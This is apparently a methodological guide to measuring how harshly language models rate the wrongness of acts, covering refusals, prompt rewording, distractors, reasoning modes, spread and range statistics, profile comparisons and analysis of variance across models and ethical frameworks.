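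The effect on this study was small because there were so few hedges, and the statistical tests gave the same results without them. But the problem replies were concentrated in one topic. Of the 66 conversations that still had no rating after the recovery, nearly nine in ten were about breaking the law.

A program that discards hedged answers can misjudge a model that hedges more often than others. Suppose a model gives 24 plain answers averaging 60 and six hedged answers averaging 40. Its average across all 30 answers is 56, but a program that keeps only the plain numbers will report 60. If a second model never hedges and averages 58, the program will put the two models in the wrong order.

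A refusal contains no rating, but the researcher can work out how much it might matter. If a model gives 28 ratings that average 60 and refuses twice, counting the refusals as 0 gives an average of 56, and counting them as 100 gives about 63. A difference between models smaller than this range may depend on the refusals.

Missing answers can also mean that models are compared on different questions. Costa and colleagues removed a character from a model's results if even one question about it never got a valid rating, so the remaining characters varied between models. In a study of harshness, a model that refuses to rate the gravest acts will have a misleadingly low average. The comparison should use only scenarios that every model rated, with each model's refusals reported beside it. Technical failures should also be logged, but separately from refusals, because a server error is unrelated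 to the act being rated.

### What rewording does to verdicts

Most studies of rewording measure verdicts instead of ratings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the largest such study discussed here, used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Four other models chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault", producing about 129,000 judgements of the rewritten versions. The researchers compared each judgement with the same model's most common verdict over three runs of the original dilemma.

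| Change to the dilemma | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or adding or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling it from another point of view | 24.3% |

The models' judgements also changed between repeats on 4 to 13 per cent of the unchanged dilemmas, depending on the model. The 7.5 per cent for trivial edits is therefore no more than ordinary variation, while the effect of changing the point of view is clearly real. The effect of the persuasive remarks is harder to interpret, because other people's opinions might count as evidence about who was at fault.

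Changes to the instructions had effects of a similar size or larger. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original dilemmas, and moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate text that sets up the conversation, changed 22.5 per cent. Moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Testing models with the instructions in only one place could therefore create or hide a difference between them.

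When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models respond freely, 55 per cent of verdicts changed. The models blamed the narrator alone in 9 per cent of cases, down from 38 per cent. Some of this change may have occurred because free text is hard to convert into one of five verdicts. Two people who tried it agreed on only 66 per cent of replies. The tests of instructions used only 100 original dilemmas, chosen so that four verdicts were equally represented, and therefore included more of the ambiguous cases where verdicts change easily. Verdicts would probably change less often over the full set.

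Short scenarios with a two-way verdict seem to be much more stable. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* included ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and every model gave both scenarios the same verdict in at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, though.

The question can also steer the answer by naming what the model should consider. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* compared five versions of a prompt across 12 models. Every model chose compromises or reframed options more often when the prompt stressed resolving conflict than when it was neutral. A question about wrongness should therefore avoid extra criteria such as harm or practicality, unless the aim is to test them.

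### What irrelevant details do

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant pleasant, neutral or unpleasant material to moral questions. Their 60 distractors were half texts and half images, and included a picnic, a foul smell and a picture of garbage. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using three existing collections of moral questions.

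The largest effect came from scenarios with a clearly better option, such as choosing whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. Unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would pick the better option by more than 30 percentage points on average. However, every kind of distractor lowered it in this model, including the pleasant ones. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points in any model. Much of the drop in Llama 3.2 3B therefore seems to come from adding any text at all.

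In the test most relevant to harshness, models had to call 500 everyday acts good, acceptable or wrong. Unpleasant distractor texts raised the probability of "wrong" by more than 20 percentage points in Qwen3 4B, but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also unaffected when it judged longer stories from Reddit. This suggests that stronger models may be less easily distracted, although one larger model is weak evidence. Tests of newer models should include neutral distractors, because a comparison with no distractor cannot separate the effect of the text's mood from the effect of adding any text.

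### What switching on reasoning does

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested each of five models in two modes, first with reasoning off or at a minimum and then with reasoning on at a light setting. The researcher took the majority verdict of the three repeats in each mode. Of the 3,000 calls, 37 failed or returned unreadable answers.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Average reasoning tokens per call |
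|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

These changes are small, given that repeats within a single mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The settings also differed greatly between models. Qwen used about 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude, so the 1 per cent change for Claude shows little about what longer reasoning would do.

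On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, turning reasoning on raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of it may also be due to how the scenarios were selected, because scenarios chosen for disagreement in one run tend to show less of it in another.

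Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, likewise found only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on in a study of 22 models. Prompt wording can still affect reasoning models, though. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that four reasoning models changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts overall. All of this evidence concerns verdicts and choices, so ratings on a fine scale may not be equally stable.

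### What to fix, what to vary and how much is enough

The model version, temperature, reasoning setting, information about the user and facts of the scenario should stay the same throughout. Sauter and Schirmer found that changes such as replacing strangers with the user's family, or spelling out the good that breaking a rule would do, typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Such changes alter the moral question, so they do not count as rewording. A researcher interested in the effect of reasoning can run every model with and without it and report the two sets of ratings separately.

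The phrasing of the question, the order of the scale labels and the placement of the instructions should vary, because no single version is more correct than the others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that an apparent difference in values cannot be interpreted if an equivalent format would reverse it. The standard solution, set out by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, is to ask each question in several equivalent forms and average over them. They weighted every form equally, but noted that the analyst chooses the weights and that this choice can affect the result. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) applies the same idea to moral ratings. It found significant differences between versions of its prompt, so it averaged over six, some with the scale reversed.

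More repeats cannot make up for too few wordings. Suppose that a model's ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of 6 points over repeats of one wording, and that its averages for different wordings have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error, which is roughly how far the final average is likely to be from the one that unlimited wordings and repeats would give, is

standard error = √(8² / wordings + 6² / (wordings × repeats))

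| Wordings | Repeats of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 1.9 |

Increasing the number of repeats from 10 to 60 adds almost no information if they all use the same wording. Eighteen answers spread over six wordings are far more informative than 60 answers to one wording. Adding scenarios helps less than one might hope, because a wording that raises the rating for one scenario may raise the ratings for all of them.

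Six wordings with ten repeats of each is a reasonable default. It gives 60 answers per scenario, the number that Sauter and Schirmer collected using three forms of each question in two orders. Some models need fewer repeats. Costa and colleagues, using a scale from 0 to 5 and a temperature of 0.1, found an average standard deviation over repeats of about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for DeepSeek V3. Ten repeats from the Claude model would nearly always give the same number, so the money would be better spent on more wordings.

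A pilot with a few scenarios can show whether the default of six wordings is enough for the models being compared. The researcher calculates the difference between two models' scores separately for each wording. If one model is about 10 points harsher under all six, a few more wordings are unlikely to change the conclusion. If the results range from one model being 15 points harsher to the other being 5 points harsher, six wordings are too few to say which model is harsher.

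## Calculating the average, spread and range

Suppose four models, A to D, rate the wrongness of the same scenarios from 0 to 100 under five ethical theories. The table gives each model's average rating under each theory.

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue | Care | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 | 66 | 72 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 46 | 52 | 48 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 55 |
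| D | 40 | 85 | 40 | 85 | 50 |

Three formulas summarise each row:

average score = Σ framework averages / number of frameworks

spread over frameworks = √(Σ (framework average − average score)² / (number of frameworks − 1))

framework range = highest framework average − lowest framework average

Model C's five framework averages add up to 300, so its average score is 60. The framework averages differ from 60 by −10, 30, −15, 0 and −5, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,250. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 312.5, and the square root of that is a spread of 17.7. The range is 90 minus 45, or 45.

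| Model | Average score | Spread over frameworks | Framework range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 3.2 | 8 |
| B | 50 | 3.2 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 17.7 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 23.2 | 45 |

The spread formula divides by one less than the number of frameworks, as does the formula in *Measures of Scale*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST. This is the usual choice when the values are a sample from a larger set. If the five frameworks are the only ones of interest, dividing by 5 is also defensible, and model C's spread becomes 15.8. In Python, NumPy divides by the number of values by default, while pandas divides by one less. With five values, the choice changes the spread by about 12 per cent, so a study should state which divisor it used.

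C and D have the same average and range, but their ratings are quite different. With five values and a range of 45, the spread can be as low as 15.9, when the three middle values are all halfway between the extremes, or as high as 24.6, when two values are at one end and three at the other. C's spread is near the minimum because most of its range comes from one theory. Without deontology, C's range would fall to 15 and its average to 52.5. D's range would stay at 45 because its care average is also 85. D's averages form two groups, one at 85 and one between 40 and 50, and its overall average of 60 lies between them.

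### From raw answers to a framework average

Each number in the first table already comes from two rounds of averaging. The researcher first averages a model's repeats (and wordings, if there are several) to get one rating per scenario under each theory, then averages those ratings over scenarios to get the framework average.

Averaging within each framework first, and then across frameworks, prevents the framework with the most scenarios from dominating the result. Suppose a study sorts scenarios by moral foundation, and a model's ratings average 60 over ten care scenarios and 30 over two loyalty scenarios. Averaging all twelve ratings gives 55, while averaging the two framework averages gives 45. The second method weights the foundations equally, as readers will normally assume. This problem doesn't arise when the frameworks are ethical theories and the model rates every scenario under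 every theory, because each theory then has the same number of ratings, but it can return if the model refuses to give some of them.

### Spread over what?

A researcher can calculate at least four different spreads from the same study. To show all four, suppose model C's deontological average of 90 comes from three scenarios: Marta's lie (80), shoplifting (92) and an armed robbery (98). The 80 is the average of five repeats.

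| What varies | Values | Standard deviation | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 75, 80, 80, 80, 85 | 3.5 | The model's answers to one prompt are unsteady |
| Scenarios | 80, 92, 98 | 9.2 | The ratings separate mild wrongs from grave ones |
| Frameworks | 50, 90, 45, 60, 55 | 17.7 | The theory named in the prompt changes the rating a lot |
| Models | 70, 50, 60, 60 | 8.2 | The models differ in their average scores |

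The last row describes the group of models, not model C alone. A single standard deviation over all of C's raw answers would combine the spreads in the other three rows. A model that answers erratically when a question is repeated could then get the same figure as one that answers consistently and distinguishes well between acts.

Costa and colleagues measured two of these spreads separately in their role-play study, which covered 15 models and 100 characters. For the spread over repeats, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten answers to each question for each character, then averaged these standard deviations. For the spread over characters, they averaged the repeats first, then calculated how much those averages varied between characters. The spread over repeats was about 33 times as large in the least steady models as in the steadiest one. The spread over characters differed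 by a factor of only 1.6, from about 0.66 to 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The two spreads were almost uncorrelated across the 15 models (a correlation of −0.03, after they inverted the first measure so that high values meant steadiness), so a model's steadiness over repeats did not predict how much its answers would change with the character.

Noise in the repeats also inflates the other spreads slightly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variation in models' scores into parts due to the item, the prompt wording and the repeat. If these parts are independent, their variances add up, so the noise can be removed by subtracting variances rather than standard deviations. The variance of model C's three scenario ratings is 84. The variance over repeats is 12.5, and averaging five repeats reduces it to 2.5. If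 the other two scenarios have similar noise, subtracting 2.5 from 84 leaves 81.5, which gives a corrected spread of 9.0 instead of 9.2. The correction would have been larger if the researcher had asked only once per scenario.

Collecting more data reduces some kinds of variation but not others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance in a model's test results into data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction variance. More repeats would make the ratings of the lie and the robbery more precise, but the two acts would still differ in severity. Adding scenarios makes the average score more precise, but the spread across scenarios approaches its true value rather than zero.

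Repeats are still useful. When the same paper compared pairs of models on identical questions, the noise between repeats was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The tests included mathematics and coding problems, so the relative sizes may differ for moral ratings.

*Hidden Measurement Error* treats temperature and scoring method as fixed choices whose effects do not average out, however many scenarios or repeats a researcher adds under one setting. If a model averages 60 at one temperature and 64 at another, it is better to report both averages than to hide the difference in an error bar.

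### Why the order of calculation matters

The framework range compares averages. A researcher could also find the range over theories separately for each scenario, then average those ranges. The two methods can give completely different answers:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Theory 2 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Range | 60 | 60 | |

Both theories have an average score of 50, so the framework range is 0. But the range within each scenario is 60, so the average of those ranges is also 60. The theories' scores differ widely for both acts, and the differences cancel in the averages because they are in opposite directions.

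The average range per scenario is always at least as large as the framework range. The framework range is the difference between the highest and lowest theory averages, which equals the average difference between those two theories' scores across scenarios. In any scenario, that difference cannot exceed the range across all theories. The two measures are equal only when, in every scenario, the same theory is the harshest and the same theory is the most lenient.

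The framework range shows whether naming one theory makes the model harsher overall than naming another. The average range per scenario shows how much the choice of theory affects the judgement of a particular act, which is closer to what someone asking about one act would want to know. Only the framework range is available for moral foundations, because each scenario belongs to only one foundation.

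### How noise creates a range

The range depends only on the highest and lowest values, and noise alone will nearly always separate the highest and lowest of several averages. Suppose a model rates acts identically under every theory, but each framework average has a standard error of 3 points. The expected range is then 3 points multiplied by a constant called d2, which depends on the number of averages. Engineers use d2 in quality control, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists its values.

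| Number of frameworks | d2 | Expected range from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.693 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 3.735 | 11.2 |

SAS's *D2 Function*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula for n independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

d2 = ∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ − Φ(x)ⁿ] dx

Φ(x) is the probability that one value falls below x. (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ is the probability that all n values are above x, and Φ(x)ⁿ is the probability that all n are below x. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that x lies between the lowest and highest values. Adding this up over every possible x gives the expected distance between the lowest and highest values.

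With five frameworks, a researcher should therefore expect a range of about 7 even if the true averages are all the same. The York table also gives the standard deviation of the range, which is 0.864 times the standard error, or 2.6 points here, so ranges from about 2 to 12 would be unremarkable. If the averages in the invented table have a standard error of 3, the ranges of 8 for models A and B are no evidence that the theories affected their ratings. The ranges of 45 for C and D are far too large to be noise.

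The table also shows why ranges from studies with different numbers of frameworks are not comparable. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) finds that d2 grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of values. When the differences between frameworks are real, the range also tends to grow with the number of frameworks, because adding one can widen the range but never narrow it.

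The spread does not grow with the number of frameworks in this way, and it is easier to correct for noise. A standard error of 3 adds 9 to the variance of the framework averages. Subtracting 9 from model A's variance of 10 leaves 1, so its corrected spread is about 1 point instead of 3.2. Model C's variance falls only from 312.5 to 303.5, for a corrected spread of 17.4. With noisier data the subtraction can give a negative number, which researchers usually treat as zero. The range has no equally simple correction. Taking 7 points off model C's 45 would be wrong, because noise adds much less to a range when the framework averages really differ.

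Noise affects the average range per scenario even more. Suppose a model answers once for each combination of scenario and theory, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 6 points, and there are 25 scenarios. Averaging over the scenarios reduces the noise in each framework average to 1.2 points, so the expected framework range from noise alone is 2.8. The expected range from noise within each scenario is 14, and averaging 25 such ranges still gives about 14, which only more answers per scenario would reduce.

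The standard error should include only noise that can make the frameworks' averages differ from each other. When a model rates the same scenarios under every theory, an unusually grave set of acts raises all five averages without widening the range. With moral foundations, each average comes from a separate set of scenarios, so the standard error should also include variation from the choice of scenarios. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios and each foundation has six scenarios, each average has a standard error of about 6.1. The expected range across five foundations would then be about 14 points, even if the model put equal weight on all of them.

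### How the ends of the scale limit the spread

The ceiling effect puts a limit on the spread that depends only on the average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is

largest spread = √(average × (100 − average))

This version of the spread divides by the full number of ratings. It reaches its limit only if every rating is either 0 or 100. The range over five frameworks also has a limit, because the lowest average cannot fall below a certain point when the other four are all at 100.

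| Average | Largest possible spread | Largest possible range over five frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 40 | 100 |
| 90 | 30 | 50 |
| 95 | 21.8 | 25 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 5 |

The maximum spread is the same at both ends of the scale, so an average of 5 has the same limit as an average of 95. In the study by Fourie and colleagues, Gemini's scores for killing averaged 99.5, so their standard deviation could not exceed about 7 points. A small spread at such an average is therefore no evidence that a model is sure of its judgement.

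### The Moral Consistency Pipeline

These limits make it easy to build an index that is high for almost any model. In *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how stable the ethics of language models are. Their software generated about 500 prompts on fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment, then graded the answers of GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek from 0 to 1. Each grade combined three measures: the integrity of the wording, the absence of toxic content, and how similar the answer's content was to the prompt's. These grades are scores for the models' answers, not wrongness ratings, but their average and spread are calculated in the same way.

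| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum | Maximum | 1 − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.793 | 0.067 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.928 |

Jamshidi and colleagues conclude from the last column that both models maintained moral consistency above 92 per cent. But a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 can hardly exceed 0.5, so the index can hardly fall below 50 per cent. With an average of 0.8, the standard deviation can reach only about 0.4, so the lowest possible index is about 60 per cent. A model would get that result if a fifth of its answers earned 0 and the rest earned 1. Random grades between 0.6 and 1 would give an index of 88 per cent.

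The index also makes large differences look small. Among the models Costa and colleagues tested, the least steady had a spread over repeats 33 times that of the steadiest. On a scale from 0 to 1, those spreads are about 0.06 and 0.002. One minus the spread gives 0.94 and 0.998, so both models look very consistent.

A more basic problem is that the standard deviation is calculated across different prompts. A model could give the same answer every time it sees a prompt and still have a large spread, because some prompts are harder to answer well than others. The two models' grades had a correlation of 0.84 across prompts, so much of the variation probably came from the prompts themselves. The spread over repeats of the same prompt would measure consistency better.

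The paper also has a "Moral Stability Index", which divides the average by one plus the standard deviation. DeepSeek scores 0.748 and GPT-4-Turbo 0.740, so DeepSeek ranks as slightly more stable, although the first index put GPT-4-Turbo ahead. The order changes because the second index depends mostly on the average, and DeepSeek's grades were a little higher. In the table for this index, DeepSeek's standard deviation is 0.083 instead of 0.072. Using 0.083, DeepSeek's first index would be 0.917, just under the claimed 92 per cent.

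None of this shows that the two models were inconsistent. The average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum are useful as they are, if the reader knows they describe variation over prompts. Subtracting the standard deviation from 1 adds no information and makes a number in the units of the scale look like a percentage of consistent answers.

### What a wide framework range can mean

Telling a model to follow a moral theory can change its answers a great deal. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, usually causing some other harm or loss. Each model gave one yes-or-no answer to every version under each of ten ethical frames, for 3,780 answers in total. Nine frames told the model to be guided by a particular outlook, and the default frame named none.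 The models also had to explain their answers, and the researchers recorded how often the explanation contradicted the answer.

| Frame | Average share of "yes" (pull the lever) | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness | 67% | 6% |
| Default | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
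| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Lawful alignment | 37% | 7% |
| Familial loyalty | 31% | 9% |

The range is 51 percentage points. Noise cannot explain much of it, because if the frames made no difference, ten rates based on 378 answers each would have an expected range of at most about 8 points. But the size of the range depends heavily on which frames the study included. The range across utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology alone is 19 points. The three lowest rates are for familial loyalty, lawful alignment and safety first, which are closer to priorities than to general theories of right and wrong.

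Averaging also hides some reversals. Models pulled the lever least often overall under the familial loyalty frame, but when choosing between a best friend and five strangers, they saved the friend in 81 per cent of answers under that frame, compared with 13 per cent under fairness.

These rates are pooled over all 14 models, so they do not show the range for any single model. That range would also be much noisier. With 27 answers per frame, the expected range from chance alone could be up to about 30 points.

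A wide range is therefore good evidence that the instructions had an effect, but it does not mean the model is inconsistent. A person can give opposite verdicts on a lie without contradiction when explaining what a utilitarian and a deontologist would each say. A researcher needs to know whether model C applies the theories correctly before deciding whether its 45-point range reflects real disagreement between them.

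*MoReBench* has a smaller companion test of this skill, MoReBench-Theory, with 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. Experts again wrote the criteria, this time for reasoning strictly within one theory. Four of the theories are versions of utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and contractualism. The fifth is David Gauthier's contractarianism, based on the rules that self-interested people would agree to for mutual benefit. As in the main test, the scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not the act.

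Averaged over 14 models, the final answers scored 77 for deontology, 76 for utilitarianism, 73 or 74 for virtue ethics and contractualism, and 69 for contractarianism. Virtue ethics was further behind in the reasoning that models produced before answering, where it scored 58, significantly below deontology (66) and utilitarianism (65). The final answers are more relevant to a study of ratings because they contain the rating.

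Some models were much more even than others:

| Model | Lowest theory score | Highest theory score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5-high | 76.2 | 81.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 76.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.6 | 73.2 | 17.6 |

These gaps are ranges, so noise inflates them. If scores varied by 15 points between scenarios, five averages over 30 scenarios each would have an expected range of about 6 even if a model were equally good at all five theories, which would account for the gaps in the first two rows. Each theory also had its own scenarios and criteria, and those for contractarianism may have been harder. But that difficulty cannot explain why the gap is about five times as large for Claude Opus 4.1 as for GPT-oss-120b, because both models faced the same scenarios. The models date from 2025, and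 newer ones may score more evenly across theories.

A model's framework range can be too narrow or too wide if the model applies some theories less well than others. When it does not know how to apply a theory, it may give the same judgement it would have given without the instruction, which pulls that theory's average towards the model's usual rating and may narrow the range. That judgement would probably be utilitarian or deontological. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, all five model families gave one of those two labels to at least 75 per cent of their answers when they could choose from six. A model may also apply an exaggerated version of a theory, such as treating every broken rule as a terrible wrong under deontology, which would widen the range.

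### What a narrow framework range can mean

Model A's range of 8 could mean that it considers the acts about equally wrong from every point of view. That would be reasonable for torture or armed robbery, since all five theories condemn them. The range could also mean that A barely responds to the instruction and gives its own opinion each time.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, models pulled the lever 63 per cent of the time under the deontology frame, close to the 66 per cent under the default frame. Such a small difference could mean that the models already reason like deontologists or that they failed to follow the theory, and it can be hard to tell which. Deontology also had the highest rate of contradictions between answer and explanation, at 14 per cent. Ding and colleagues report that models often cited a rule against harming innocent people and then, when the stakes were high, chose by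 consequences anyway. If every contradiction was a "yes" with an explanation against pulling, the explanations would have supported pulling in only 49 per cent of cases. At least part of the small difference may therefore come from a failure to follow the theory.

A rating without an explanation cannot reveal this kind of contradiction. Researchers can ask the model for a short explanation on a sample of scenarios and check whether it uses the theory and supports the rating. The explanation should come after the rating, or in a separate run, because asking for it first can change the rating.

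Another check is to add a few control scenarios where the theories' implications are fairly clear. Suppose a man tells his dying grandmother he loves the jumper she knitted, when he dislikes it. She is delighted, and nobody ever finds out. A utilitarian rating should be close to 0, while a strict deontologist who rejects all lies should give a much higher one. If model A rates the lie at 35 under both theories, it is failing to apply at least one of them, and its narrow range on the other scenarios is not evidence of firm judgement.

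The opposite control is an act that every theory condemns, such as torturing a prisoner for fun, so the ratings should all be near 100. If model D rates the torture at 90 or more under deontology and care but at 50 under virtue ethics, it has applied virtue ethics incorrectly, and part of its 45-point range probably comes from the same kind of error.

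## Comparing models and estimating how harsh each one is

An average score can show that one model is harsher than another overall, but not that it is harsher in every case. The table compares model A from the invented data set with models B and C.

| Theory | A | B | C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 70 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Deontological | 74 | 54 | 90 | 20 | −16 |
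| Virtue | 66 | 46 | 45 | 20 | 21 |
| Care | 72 | 52 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Contractualist | 68 | 48 | 55 | 20 | 13 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

Model A is 20 points harsher than model B under every theory, so it is consistently harsher than B if the gap is more than noise. It is also 10 points harsher than model C on average, but C is 16 points harsher under deontology.

### Harsher than whom?

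For about a century, psychologists have studied harsh and lenient raters, mostly people who mark essays or assess employees. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating quality and found that researchers defined leniency and severity in several ways. The most common measure compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale. By that measure, models A, C and D are harsh because they average more than 50, and B is neither harsh nor lenient. But the result also depends on what is being rated, and every model would have looked harsh if all the scenarios had been murders.

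Other researchers in the review defined a severe rater as one who gives worse ratings than the person being rated deserves. Applying that definition requires knowing the correct rating, which nobody does for a moral scenario. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) gives a more usable definition, in which a severe rater's scores are consistently too low compared with those of a group of raters or with benchmark ratings. On a wrongness scale, a harsh rater's scores are too high instead. The comparison group can be other models, as here, or people.

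The model under study should not be part of its own comparison group, because its ratings would pull the group's average towards its own. Here is A against the other three models:

| Theory | A | Average of B, C and D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 70 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Deontological | 74 | 76.3 | −2.3 |
| Virtue | 66 | 43.7 | 22.3 |
| Care | 72 | 65.7 | 6.3 |
| Contractualist | 68 | 51.0 | 17.0 |

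A is harsher than this group by 13.3 points on average, but slightly more lenient under deontology, so it is not consistently harsh. B comes closer to being consistently lenient. It scores below the average of A, C and D under all five theories, although the gap under utilitarianism is only 3.3 points, which could easily be noise.

### Why correlation misses harshness

Researchers often compare raters by correlating their ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. A and B have a correlation of 1 because subtracting 20 from every rating does not change the differences between theories. A researcher who looked only at correlations would conclude that A and B were interchangeable.

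Correlation also doesn't measure how widely the ratings vary. A and C have a correlation of 0.85, although A's framework range is 8 points and C's is 45.

In *Assessing similarity between profiles*, Cronbach and Gleser (1953) proposed a measure that responds to these differences. A profile here is one model's row of framework averages. The researcher squares the difference between two models' averages for each theory and adds up the squares. For models A and C, the total is 1,410, or an average of 282 per theory.

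As Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, explains, this distance combines three kinds of difference. Level is the average of a profile, scatter is how widely its scores vary, and shape is the information that remains, such as which scores are highest. If scatter is the standard deviation over frameworks, the split is

mean squared difference = (level₁ − level₂)² + (scatter₁ − scatter₂)² + 2 × scatter₁ × scatter₂ × (1 − correlation)

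The split is exact only with population standard deviations, which divide by the number of frameworks. These are 2.83 for A and 15.81 for C, slightly smaller than the spreads given earlier. The three parts for A and C are

- level: (70 − 60)² = 100
- scatter: (2.83 − 15.81)² = 168.6
- shape: 2 × 2.83 × 15.81 × (1 − 0.85) = 13.4

Most of the distance between A and C therefore comes from how strongly they respond to the choice of theory. About a third comes from harshness. Very little comes from shape, because both models give their highest average to deontology and their lowest to virtue ethics.

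| Pair | Mean squared difference | Level | Scatter | Shape | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 282 | 100 | 168.6 | 13.4 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 282 | 100 | 168.6 | 13.4 | 0.85 |
| C and D | 160 | 0 | 24.3 | 135.7 | 0.79 |

A and B differ only in level. C and D have the same level and differ mostly in shape, because D is much harsher under care. The row comparing A with C is identical to the row comparing B with C, although A is 10 points above C and B is 10 points below it. Squaring removes the sign, so a distance cannot show which of two models is harsher. The researcher needs the signed difference between their averages to see that.

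Correlations can also be misleading when all raters share an obvious pattern. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 measures of similarity using people's ratings of their emotions. Most people report more positive emotions than negative ones, so the raw correlations were high for nearly every pair of people. When a shared pattern could distort the result, the paper recommends avoiding the ordinary correlation and subtracting each item's typical rating before comparing raters.

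The same would happen with moral ratings, since almost any two models will rate torture as worse than a white lie. In the invented table, subtracting each theory's average over the four models changes the correlation between A and C from 0.85 to −0.64. Compared with the other models, A is lenient under deontology and C is harsh. Some of this drop is an artefact, because the four models' deviations from their average must sum to zero, which pushes the correlations between models down. The artefact would be smaller with more models.

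### How much of the variation is harshness?

The twenty framework averages in the invented table differ because some models are harsher than others, some theories produce higher ratings, and some models respond unusually to particular theories. Statisticians call the last of these an interaction. Analysis of variance measures how much each of the three contributes to the differences.

1. Find the average of all twenty numbers, which is 60.
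2. Subtract it from each model's average. The model effects are +10 for A, −10 for B and 0 for C and D.
3. Subtract it from each theory's average over the four models. Deontology averages 75.75, so its effect is +15.75.
4. Predict each number by adding the two effects to 60. For C under deontology the prediction is 60 + 0 + 15.75 = 75.75.
5. Subtract the prediction from the actual number. C's actual average is 90, so its interaction with deontology is +14.25.
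6. Square the effects and interactions and add them up over all twenty numbers.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,000 | 22.3% |
| Frameworks | 1,980 | 44.2% |
| Model-by-framework interaction | 1,500 | 33.5% |
| Total | 4,480 | 100% |

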